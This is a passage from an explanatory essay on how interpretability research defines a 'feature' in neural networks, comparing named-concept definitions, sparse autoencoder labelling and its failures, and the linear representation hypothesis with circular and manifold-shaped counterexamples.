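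*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing language models that had not been trained on such machines. The team gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 machines, chosen partly because the models predicted them well. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. For some machines, this was better than is possible from the correct next-letter probabilities alone. When the team replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, the models' predictions shifted towards those that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. But a belief determines the next-letter probabilities, so the part of the belief that encodes those probabilities could account for the whole shift.

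Evidence from ordinary text is more limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of latents that might form such shapes. Only a few passed tests of whether the shape itself added predictive information, and the paper calls its findings preliminary.

These beliefs are in one sense properties of the input, because they depend only on the symbols so far. But they seem to be about the machine that produced the symbols, which is not in the text. A sceptic could say that the network merely sorts sequences by what tends to follow them. The experiments can't rule this out, because sequences that lead to the same belief also have the same likely continuations. Shai and colleagues also point out that infinitely many machines could generate the same data. They expect a network to represent the states of the smallest one,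 which may not be the machine the researchers built. Choosing between these descriptions requires a theory of what determines a representation's content.

### Sorting the definitions

"Property of the input" is therefore too narrow as an account of content. It fits a dog's snout, but it fits a hidden state only awkwardly and a loop counter not at all. The main candidates for a definition divide as follows:

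| A feature is... | Concerns | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a concept people can name | Content | It leaves open which part of the network represents the concept |
| a direction in activation space | Vehicle | A direction need not stand for anything |
| a latent of a sparse autoencoder | Vehicle | Training produces latents whether or not anyone can interpret them |
| a property to which a large enough network would give its own neuron | Both | The property is a content, but only a vehicle can show that it qualifies |
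| a structure that changes the output when someone changes it | Vehicle | The effect alone does not determine what the structure represents |
| a variable in the network's algorithm | Both | Some part of the network must carry the variable, and its values need a meaning, though perhaps only a mathematical one |
| a part of the shortest description of the activations | Vehicle | The description can be short without being about anything |
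| a state whose function is to carry information | Both | It must be a state of the network and be about something |

Definitions that combine the two views often have to refer to both the input and the network. For example, one survey defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts, which requires a rule for when a direction and a concept correspond. Without that rule, we can't say whether a direction that responds to dogs and wolves is a feature for "dog", a feature for "canine", or not a feature.

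## Can a feature be defined as a concept people can name?

Under the simplest definition, a feature is a concept that people can name and that some part of the network responds to. Rai and colleagues define a feature this way. To apply this definition, researchers need a rule for when a part of a network corresponds to a concept. Some start with a list of concepts and look for neurons that match, while others start with a latent and try to describe it.

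### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, started from a list. They studied image classifiers in which each neuron scans the whole image, which gives a map of how strongly it responds at each position. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect images in which people have labelled concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The team's collection, Broden, covers more than a thousand scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.
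2. Run the images through the network and record every neuron's map.
3. For each neuron, find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and highlight the regions above the threshold.
4. Compare the highlighted regions with the regions that people labelled.

The comparison uses a score called intersection over union. For neuron *k* and concept *c*,

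IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*c(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*c(*x*)|,

where *M*ₖ(*x*) is the set of highlighted pixels in image *x*, *L*c(*x*) is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the images. In words, it is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts qualify, the neuron gets the one with the highest score.

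This is a low bar, since two regions of the same size need only about 8% of each to overlap. The bar is low partly because the threshold in the third step leaves a neuron highlighting only about 0.5% of the total image area. For a concept that covers 10% of the area, even a neuron that highlighted nothing outside the concept would score only 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes how many neurons count as detectors but not how networks rank against each other. The method is therefore better for comparing networks than for establishing what one neuron detects.

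They also asked people to judge the labels for neurons that people could describe consistently. In a network trained to recognise scenes, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people for the last of these layers. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Broden has too few words for the simple patterns that early layers respond to, and a neuron that matches a concept missing from Broden gets a low score, however clear the concept is.

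Bau and colleagues tested whether the neurons that match concepts are special. Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of neurons were as easy to interpret as single ones. If so, nameable concepts would turn up in most directions, and finding one at a neuron would be unremarkable. The test replaced the activation *f*(*x*) of the 256 neurons in that last layer with *Qf*(*x*), where *Q* is a random rotation of the activation space. Each new coordinate mixes many of the old neurons, and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged.

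After the rotation, 80% fewer concepts had a matching coordinate, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. This is good evidence that training lines some concepts up with neurons. But the rotation removed no information, because the original directions were all still in the space. The experiment therefore bears on which directions match a named concept, not on which concepts the network represents. Some matches probably arise by chance, since a random rotation still left a fifth as many concepts with a matching coordinate.

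### Writing the labels automatically

A sparse autoencoder trained on a language model can have millions of latents, and no list of concepts is long enough to cover them, so researchers usually start with the latent. In automated labelling, one language model reads passages in which the latent fires and writes a description of the latent. Another model uses the description to predict where the latent fires in new passages. More accurate predictions give the latent a higher interpretability score. The non-profit research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents from the language model GPT-2 this way would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

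The score depends on the whole procedure as well as the latent. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues compared four scoring methods on two language models and found that procedural choices accounted for most of the variation in scores. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore risky.

A label can also be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a latent in layer 29 of the language model Llama 3.1 that an automated procedure had labelled "references to coffee". The latent fires on the letters "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", so the latent's effect on the output matched the letters and not the label. Another latent, supposedly for Morocco, fires on "morsel" and "morals".

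One could reply that only the label was wrong, since "words containing *coff*" is a good description of the latent. The same study found a latent in layer 18 that fires on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, so researchers can tell a latent for a topic from a latent for a string of letters. The reply works, but it makes the definition much more permissive, because few latents would be excluded if any property that someone can put into words counted as a concept.

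### Specificity and sensitivity

A label can fail in two ways. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) distinguishes them as follows:

- specificity is the probability that the concept is present, given that the latent fires;
- sensitivity is the probability that the latent fires, given that the concept is present.

Machine-learning researchers usually call specificity "precision" and sensitivity "recall". Suppose that 100 passages out of 1,000 are about coffee, and that a latent fires on 20 passages, 19 of which are about coffee. Its specificity is 95%, but its sensitivity is only 19%. Someone who looked only at the passages where it fires would think it was an excellent coffee detector. The coffin study found the opposite failure in a latent labelled as mentions of climate change, which fires on more than 96% of all tokens. It would fire on nearly every mention of climate change, but its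 firing is almost no evidence that the text mentions climate change.

Specificity is easier to check, because the researcher only has to look at text where the latent fires. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* for four latents from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, chosen because they were easy to interpret. The latents seemed to respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Another model graded passages where the latents fired, from 0 if the label was irrelevant to 3 if it described the text cleanly. The concept was present in most places where the latents fired.

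Measuring sensitivity requires finding the concept in text without using the latent. In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers asked the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 160,000 snippets of text from 0 to 10 for their relevance to each concept. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. For each of the other three concepts, the latent did not fire at all in most of the relevant snippets. The brain science latent did not fire on a passage about how nerve fibres regrow, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rated 10, and the tourist attraction latent did not fire on a description of the temple of Angkor Wat.

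The researchers then looked for latents that did better. One that responds to the history of tourist attractions fired on every snippet rated 9 or above. The most sensitive latent for transit infrastructure was hard to interpret, and the one for brain science seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, whether or not they involved the brain. The researchers suggest that several latents may cover a broad concept together, though they could not find a set of interpretable latents that covered every clear case. They present these results as informal, but the failures are hard to dismiss as bad luck because the three original latents had been showcase examples.

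Another explanation is that the labels were too broad. A latent might fire on every instance of some narrower concept that nobody had written down. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by not using labels. They showed a language model 15 passages in which a latent fired, asked for 10 new passages like them, and counted how many of the new passages made the latent fire.

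They tried this on an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested did well. But of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages does not seem to explain these failures. Human judges who did not know where the passages came from rated 79% of those that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

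About 6% of the clearly nameable latents had poor sensitivity, a much smaller problem than Anthropic's three examples suggest. The true share could be larger. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the latents in their million-latent autoencoders because they were too rare or did not fire reliably on shortened passages, and the remaining latents may be simpler than average. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders.

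### Nameable latents in untrained networks

If a high interpretability score were evidence that a network had learned a concept, a network that had learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with Pythia, a family of open language models, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder.

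To score a label, they showed a model passages with certain tokens marked and asked whether the marks were in the places where the latent fires. The resulting number is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. A summary on the website Paper Notes lists these scores for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights:

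| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained | 0.79 |
| Random weights, but trained word vectors | 0.87 |
| All weights random, at the same scale as the trained ones | 0.87 |
| Weights as they were before training | 0.88 |
| Trained, but with new random noise in place of each token | 0.50 |

The untrained networks scored higher than the trained one. This may be because a language model starts by turning each token into a vector, and even in a random network the same token always gets the same vector. If an activation is a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary, *x* = *Dz* with most entries of *z* equal to zero, then multiplying it by random weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions change, but *z* is as sparse as before, so an autoencoder can still find it. In the last row, where a token has no consistent vector, the scores drop to the level of guessing, which supports this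 explanation.

Other researchers blamed the scores. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a contributor pointed out that autoencoders trained on random networks have many latents that fire on a single token. Another model can easily describe such a latent and predict when it fires. Heap and colleagues print examples of this from their random networks, where one latent fires on "trainers", another on "papers" and another on "tasks". The discussion also quotes a 2023 Anthropic experiment in which the latents of a random one-layer model either fired on single tokens or made little sense to the researchers.

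Heap and colleagues largely agree, and they measured the difference. For each latent, they calculated the entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token *i*. A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later latents are more abstract, but stayed low in random ones. Only trained models had latents with both high entropy and good labels. Heap and colleagues conclude that average scores are poor evidence of learned concepts, but they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

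That conclusion seems right, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues reached a similar one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They used ordinary trained models but fixed parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

The result is more awkward for the definition than for autoencoders. "The word *trainers*" is a concept people can name, and part of the random network responds to it, so by this definition the random network has that feature. A defender can accept this, but then finding a feature in a network is no evidence that the network has learned anything. The defender can instead require features to be learned, but that condition is unrelated to whether people can name the concept.

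### Concepts that nobody has named

Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a concept people can name, but rejected this definition because a network may use properties of its input that people do not understand. Their example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold might learn to use a chemical structure in its predictions that people do not understand at first. Under this definition, the structure would not count as a feature until someone named it, which would be odd because AlphaFold would already be using it.

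That example is hypothetical, but Ilyas and colleagues found real patterns in photographs that people cannot see. Results from chess are more hopeful. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguish the lines of play it prefers from those it rejects. They kept the directions that human games did not already explain and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

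One could therefore reply to Elhage and colleagues that a feature should be a concept people could learn to name, whether or not they have done so. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing words will often fail to match a machine's concepts, and that people should coin new words for them. In one demonstration, they trained a vector for a new word without changing the rest of a language model, then used the word to control the length of the model's answers.

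Anyone can attach a name to anything, so the revised definition must also require that people can recognise new cases of the concept. The chess study tested something like this, but it had only four players, and practice alone may have helped them. Learning to find certain moves also does not show that the players grasped the same concept as AlphaZero. There may also be patterns that no person could learn to recognise. The revised definition would exclude these patterns even if a network depended on them.

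### Dog or greyhound?

Defining a feature as a concept people can name does not determine whether a network has one feature for dogs or a hundred features for breeds. A photograph of a greyhound is also a photograph of a dog, a mammal and an animal, and people can name all of these concepts.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* found more than 150 latents in Llama 3.1 with "coffee" in their labels, including five in layer 18. The five labels seem to cover different parts of the subject, such as cafés and coffee culture, or drinks like wine and coffee. To test this, the researchers wrote ten terms to fit each label. If the labels were accurate, each latent should have responded most strongly to its own terms. After rescaling, the matching latent had the strongest response for only two of the five lists. The supposed drinks latent fired after phrases such as "cup of", including in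 "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone.

Data could be used to choose between names. Suppose a latent fires on every greyhound and on nothing else. "Dog" and "greyhound" both have perfect specificity, but "dog" has low sensitivity, so "greyhound" is the better label. This method works less well if the latent fires strongly on greyhounds and weakly on all other dogs, because what the feature is would then depend on the activation threshold. *Network Dissection* keeps only the top 0.5% of activations, which could make the latent a greyhound detector, whereas counting every activation above zero makes it a dog detector.

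What counts as a feature also depends on which concepts are on the list. Broden merges "left front cat leg" into "cat" and "leg", so the method cannot detect that a neuron responds only to left legs. Larger autoencoders make it harder to choose a list, because they tend to split one nameable latent into several, each of which may also have a name.

Perhaps there is no single correct level of detail, and a network can have features for both dogs and greyhounds. That is a sensible view of concepts, since everyday concepts overlap without causing problems. But on this view we could not count features, and a complete list of them would have no natural end.

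### Three tests

The definition provides a test for one concept at a time. Given labelled examples, a scoring method and a cut-off, anyone can check whether a neuron or latent matches "dog". It provides no way to list all the features in a network, because nobody can list all the concepts.

Labels that people write in advance keep the definition from being circular. Automated labelling carries more risk of circularity because a model writes each description to fit a particular latent. Testing the descriptions on new text prevents this, but the tests need to include text that fits the description but might not activate the latent.

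The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are strong evidence against the claim that every part of a network's computation matches a nameable concept. The claim that many parts do is much safer, and the rotation experiment is evidence that nameable neurons are not an accident. But it does not follow that names help to predict behaviour. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, models that could look up another model's active latents, with their labels, predicted its behaviour no better than models that had only read the transcript.

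## Can a feature be defined as a direction in activation space?

A definition based on directions starts from the network instead of from human vocabulary, so a network could have a feature that nobody has named. Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its usual form. Each feature *i* has a fixed vector **a**ᵢ, and the activation for an input is the sum

**x** = *z*₁**a**₁ + *z*₂**a**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**a**ₘ,

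where *z*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* for that input, and is zero when the feature is absent. In an invented layer with two dimensions, suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has the vector (1, 1). A text with a cat value of 3 and a happy value of 2 gives the activation 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (5, 2).

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store features as directions in activation space. An early source of the idea was the discovery that arithmetic on word vectors can give meaningful results, such as "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen".

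### Two claims in one formula

In a July 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah pointed out that the formula combines two claims:

- Features are one-dimensional. Each has a single vector, and only the amount of it varies.
- Features behave linearly. When two features are present, their vectors add up, and when a feature is more intense, its vector gets longer.

The second claim can be true without the first. Suppose a network represents colour in a plane, with each hue at a different angle. A more intense colour would lie further from the origin at the same angle, and changing the hue would change the angle. This feature has two dimensions, but it can still be scaled and added to others.

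Olah thinks the claim that features add and scale matters more than the claim that they are one-dimensional. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability research can adapt with little change. If features do not add and scale, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to interpret weights. But whether features are one-dimensional matters a great deal for a definition. Each ray in the colour plane has a fixed meaning and is a direction, but there are infinitely many rays and none is special. If features are defined as directions, researchers must therefore count infinitely many colour features or choose a few arbitrarily.

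Smith, in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, because finding many features represented as directions does not rule out other kinds of representation.

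Defining a feature as a direction works only if the strong version is true. If even a few features are not directions, then being a direction can't be what makes something a feature, and the weak version becomes a claim about features defined in another way. Neither version requires the directions to be intelligible. Smith treats intelligibility as a further assumption, and a network could store everything along directions that mean nothing to people.

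### Every vector is a direction

Any plane contains infinitely many directions, so the definition needs a further criterion for which ones are features. The formula doesn't provide one, because any network satisfies it in at least two trivial ways. One is to treat each coordinate as a feature, which makes **x** the sum of its coordinates times the basis vectors. The other is to give every possible input its own feature, which has a value of 1 for that input and 0 for all others, and use the input's activation as the feature's vector.

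The formula becomes a real claim only when someone fixes the values *z*ᵢ without looking at the network. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) does this by defining a feature as a function from texts to numbers, such as whether the text is a question. These functions exist independently of any language model, and a given model may or may not store them linearly. This is a sensible way to state the hypothesis, but it makes the direction the place where the network stores the feature, not the feature itself.

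### Writing and reading

Even when everyone agrees on the features, each one can have two directions, one for writing it and one for reading it. In the invented layer, the network writes "cat" along (1, 0), but the vector that reads "cat" correctly is (1, −1). For the activation (5, 2), multiplying and adding as in a probe gives 5 − 2 = 3, which is the cat value. Reading along (1, 0) would give 5, which is the cat value plus the happy value. The vector that reads "happy" is (0, 1), which gives 2.

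| Feature | Written along | Read along | Reading of (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 3 |
| Happy | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 |

A feature's reading vector must give 1 when applied to that feature's writing vector and 0 when applied to every other feature's. The two vectors can point in different directions, and here they are 45 degrees apart. Someone who confuses them might add the reading vector (1, −1) to make the text more about cats. The activation would then become (6, 1), which raises the cat value from 3 to 5 but also lowers the happy value from 2 to 1.

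Garg and colleagues show how far apart a feature's writing and reading directions can be. They start with many nearly orthogonal unit vectors **c**ᵢ, and two further vectors **p** and **q** that are nearly orthogonal to these and to each other. They write feature *i* along **c**ᵢ + *λ***p** and read it along **c**ᵢ + *λ***q**. Because **p** and **q** are nearly orthogonal, the large shared parts barely interfere, and each reading is still approximately correct. If *λ* is 3, a feature's writing and reading directions are almost perpendicular (cosine about 0.1), while the writing directions of two different features almost coincide (cosine about 0.9).

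This proof shows that such a case is possible, but not that it occurs in trained models. Garg and colleagues also prove that the odd geometry disappears if all the writing and reading vectors have lengths close to one. But the reading and writing directions do differ in practice. A sparse autoencoder has one set of weights for reading each latent and another for writing it. Garg and colleagues say this has caused confusion over which of them is the "true" feature vector, and they argue that a feature has both.

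A feature can also be written linearly without being linearly readable. Suppose a layer has to store *m* features, of which at most *k* are present at once. A number of neurons proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough if the features can be read by any method. Garg and colleagues prove that the layer needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) neurons if each feature has to be read with a single vector. Olah considered requiring features to be almost linearly readable, but was not confident that this requirement belonged in the definition.

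### Angles and coordinates

Researchers often measure the angle between two directions to judge whether the features are related. In the invented layer, the writing directions for "cat" and "happy" are 45 degrees apart. Now change the coordinates with the matrix

*A* = [1 −1; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. This turns the activation (5, 2) into (3, 2), leaves (1, 0) where it was and moves (1, 1) to (0, 1). If the next layer's weights undo the change, the network computes exactly what it did before. But the two writing directions are now 90 degrees apart, and each has become identical to its reading direction.

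The sum in the formula still holds after this change, with the same values *z*ᵢ, but the angles and lengths are different. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace the problem to how writing and reading vectors transform. When activations change from **x** to *A***x**, a writing vector **a** becomes *A***a**, but a reading vector **b** becomes (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ**b**. A computer stores both as lists with the same number of entries, so it is easy to compare them as if they were the same kind of vector.

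The changes that leave a network's function intact differ from one part of the network to another. An attention layer compares a query vector from one position in the text with a key vector from another by taking their dot product. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys has no effect on the result. In the standard design, any other invertible linear change to the queries also has no effect if a matching change to the keys cancels it. Some of these changes alter the angle between two keys, so that angle is not determined by the function the network computes.

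Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff performs well, but they do dispute that such angles explain why.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are facts about that particular network. But anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion from the angles would have to show that they stay the same when the network is trained again.

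Another response is to choose the coordinates according to a principle. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch did this for the last step of a language model, where the model multiplies a vector for the text so far, **λ**, by a vector for each possible next token, **γ**. The larger the product, the more probable the token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why the output cannot determine the coordinates. Replacing **γ** with *A*(**γ** − **γ**₀) and **λ** with (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ**λ**, where *A* is any invertible matrix and **γ**₀ is any fixed vector, changes the product to **λ** · **γ** − **λ** · **γ**₀. The second term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the model converts the products into probabilities.

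Since every invertible *A* gives the same output, Park and coauthors are free to choose one. They choose an inner product (a rule for measuring angles and lengths) that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. Causally separable concepts can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it is masculine or feminine. An inner product can also convert reading vectors into writing vectors, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) credits this one with unifying probing and steering.

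It is reasonable to choose an inner product because it makes unrelated concepts orthogonal, but then finding that those concepts are orthogonal is not a discovery. The test is whether other concepts, which played no part in the choice, are orthogonal too. Even that may be weak evidence. Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Satvik Golechha and coauthors that nearly any two directions in a high-dimensional space are close to orthogonal, and that whitening, a standard rescaling of data, can produce the same pattern.

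### Linear with respect to which features?

As Elhage and colleagues noted, whether the formula holds also depends on the list of features. Imagine a layer that represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle around the origin. Three people could describe these activations with three different lists:

| Features | Does the sum formula hold? | Can one vector read each feature exactly? |
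|---|---|---|
| Seven features, one for each day, with values of 0 or 1 | Yes | No |
| One feature, the number of the day from 1 to 7 | No | No |
| Two features, the horizontal and vertical coordinates | Yes | Yes |

With the first list, the vector for Monday gives 1 on Monday, about 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday, and negative numbers on the other days. A cut-off at 0.8 would identify Monday correctly, but the feature is supposed to be 0 on every day except Monday, and these values aren't. The second list fails because no straight line can follow a circle. Without a list of features, even someone who knew the activations perfectly could not say whether this representation was linear.

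### Circles for days and months

The circles that Engels and colleagues found in real language models are of this kind. Under their test, a multidimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first, and features for different dog breeds an example of the second. A feature that cannot be split either way is irreducible.

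Real data never fit such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how reducible a feature is. They grouped similar latents from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 and found one group in which the days of the week formed a circle. One coordinate carried at least 0.95 bits of information about the other at every rotation of the circle's plane. The groups for days, months and years all ranked among the 28 most irreducible of 1,000.

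Their evidence that models use the circles comes from prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", 49 for days and 144 for months. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B 29 and 143. The intervention had three steps:

1. Reduce the activations on the day or month to the five dimensions in which they vary most, and fit a linear map from these to the correct points on a circle.
2. Replace the point for the original day with the point for another day.
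3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, so that the model cannot get the original day from elsewhere.

In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. It usually worked better than replacing all five dimensions. When the team placed the point at other angles and distances from the centre, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday, as expected if the circle represents continuous time.

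Fitting the map to a circle could have imposed the shape on the data. The team therefore repeated the intervention in Mistral using the plane that the autoencoder had found without a search for circles. The average effect was 2.01 on their scale, down from 2.58 but still substantial. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 day problems right, so a circle in the activations does not necessarily help with the arithmetic.

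The results are strong evidence against the claim that all features are one-dimensional, but not against the claim that features add and scale. In GPT-2, the radius of the circle seems to track intensity, which would make the whole shape a cone, as Olah's account predicts. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) first called their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, then changed "Linear" to "One-Dimensionally Linear" after other researchers pointed out the distinction.

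It is less clear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and they do not know whether their method misses them or there are few to find. Their measures also vary by degree, so there is no sharp boundary between one two-dimensional feature and two related features.

### Storing by size instead of direction

A more serious challenge is a network in which features do not scale, which Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) report in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running activation, to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. All the networks learned the task, with accuracies from 95% for the smallest to 100% for the larger ones.

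If the networks store each position in its own subspace, replacing that subspace with its value from another sequence should change only the token in that position. The team searched for subspaces that worked this way, first for single tokens and then for pairs of neighbouring tokens. These are the success rates:

| Size of the activation | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
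| Subspaces for single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspaces for pairs of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Size-based code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The last row shows a test of a different idea, which Csordás and colleagues call an onion representation. The small networks seem to add up the vectors of all the tokens, with a different size for each position. The output stage recognises the largest, and the network subtracts it after producing that token, so that the output stage can recognise the next. The number 352 similarly stores three digits in a single value, and one can recover them by subtracting 300 and then 50. In the test, Csordás and colleagues replaced a token by subtracting its vector and adding another's, both scaled for the position.

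In the idealised version of this code, "*c* in second place" and "*c* in third place" have the same direction and differ only in length. One could still write the activation as a sum of features, one for each token in each place. But the features would no longer have separate directions, and lengthening a vector would change the token's position, not its intensity.

The evidence for this comes from the small networks, where the search for subspaces failed. The search was probably strong enough, since it succeeded on networks of the same size that did not receive their own output as input. Linear and more flexible probes also failed to recover the whole sequence at once from the 64-dimensional networks. The last row is not enough evidence on its own, because the size-based intervention also works on the largest networks, which do have separate subspaces.

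The networks were tiny, and the code suits only data that the network reads back in order. Larger networks used subspaces when they had room for them. Csordás and colleagues reply that language models also have far more features than dimensions, so they may be under similar pressure. That is possible, but they did not test it. The experiment does refute the claim that neural networks in general store features only as directions. It also shows how researchers could miss such cases, since most methods for intervening on networks test only for linear structure.

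### A curve that counts characters

Line breaking in the large language model Claude 3.5 Haiku is a harder case to classify. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains.

When the team averaged the activations for each value of this character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. A linear probe after an early layer still predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985. A probe can succeed on such a curve because one direction through it rises with the count, so someone relying only on the probe would have reported a "character count" direction.

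The team also found ten latents that each respond to a range of counts. For example, one fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. Using only these ten, they could rebuild the curve closely, with slight kinks. Removing the six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line.

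The curve has practical advantages for the model. Along a single direction, 150 counts would have to be very close together or spread over an enormous range, while 150 orthogonal directions would use too much of the activation space. A curve can also be rotated. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count to line up with the curve for the line width, with a small offset. The cosine between matching points is at most about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 after it. The head then responds strongly when the line is almost full. If each quantity lay along a single direction, the head could only multiply them, and the result would rise steadily without marking the end of the line.

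Gurnee and colleagues think one can describe the representation either as ten discrete features or as one curved feature. The curved description has the advantage of replacing many small interactions with a single rotation, but researchers can find the discrete features without knowing in advance what to look for. The team made little progress when they first tried probes alone, because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports latents with similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models, and adds that automatic labels often omit their role in counting.

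Both descriptions fit the same activations, so defining a feature as a direction is not false here. But this definition gives ten features where another gives one, and a different autoencoder might divide the same curve into more or fewer pieces.

### Sums of curves

Researchers have since found more curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) filled in templates with values of a continuous concept, such as temperature, age or colour, and plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Activations for similar values were close together on smooth, often curved surfaces, which the researchers call manifolds. When they moved an activation step by step from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

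They propose a more general formula, in which the activation is a sum of points, one from each active manifold:

**x** = *f*₁(*m*₁) + *f*₂(*m*₂) + …

Here *m*ᵢ is a position on manifold *i*, and *f*ᵢ maps that position into activation space. If every manifold is a ray, this reduces to the original formula. Bhalla and colleagues present the general formula as a model to reason with and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

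The new formula drops the claim that features are one-dimensional but still assumes that they combine by addition, so that assumption needs testing. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tested it for two quantities that a language model tracks, the mean and the standard deviation of a distribution. If they combine by addition, the change in activation from varying the mean alone, added to the change from varying the standard deviation alone, should predict the activation for any combination of the two. The predicted activations did not match the real ones.

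This could mean that features do not always add, or that the mean and the standard deviation are two dimensions of a single feature, in which case we shouldn't expect their effects to add. To decide when several dimensions form one feature, Olah suggests looking for continuity, and Engels and colleagues look for statistical dependence. Without such a criterion, one could defend the formula against any failure of addition by merging the features that failed to add.

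### Applying the definition

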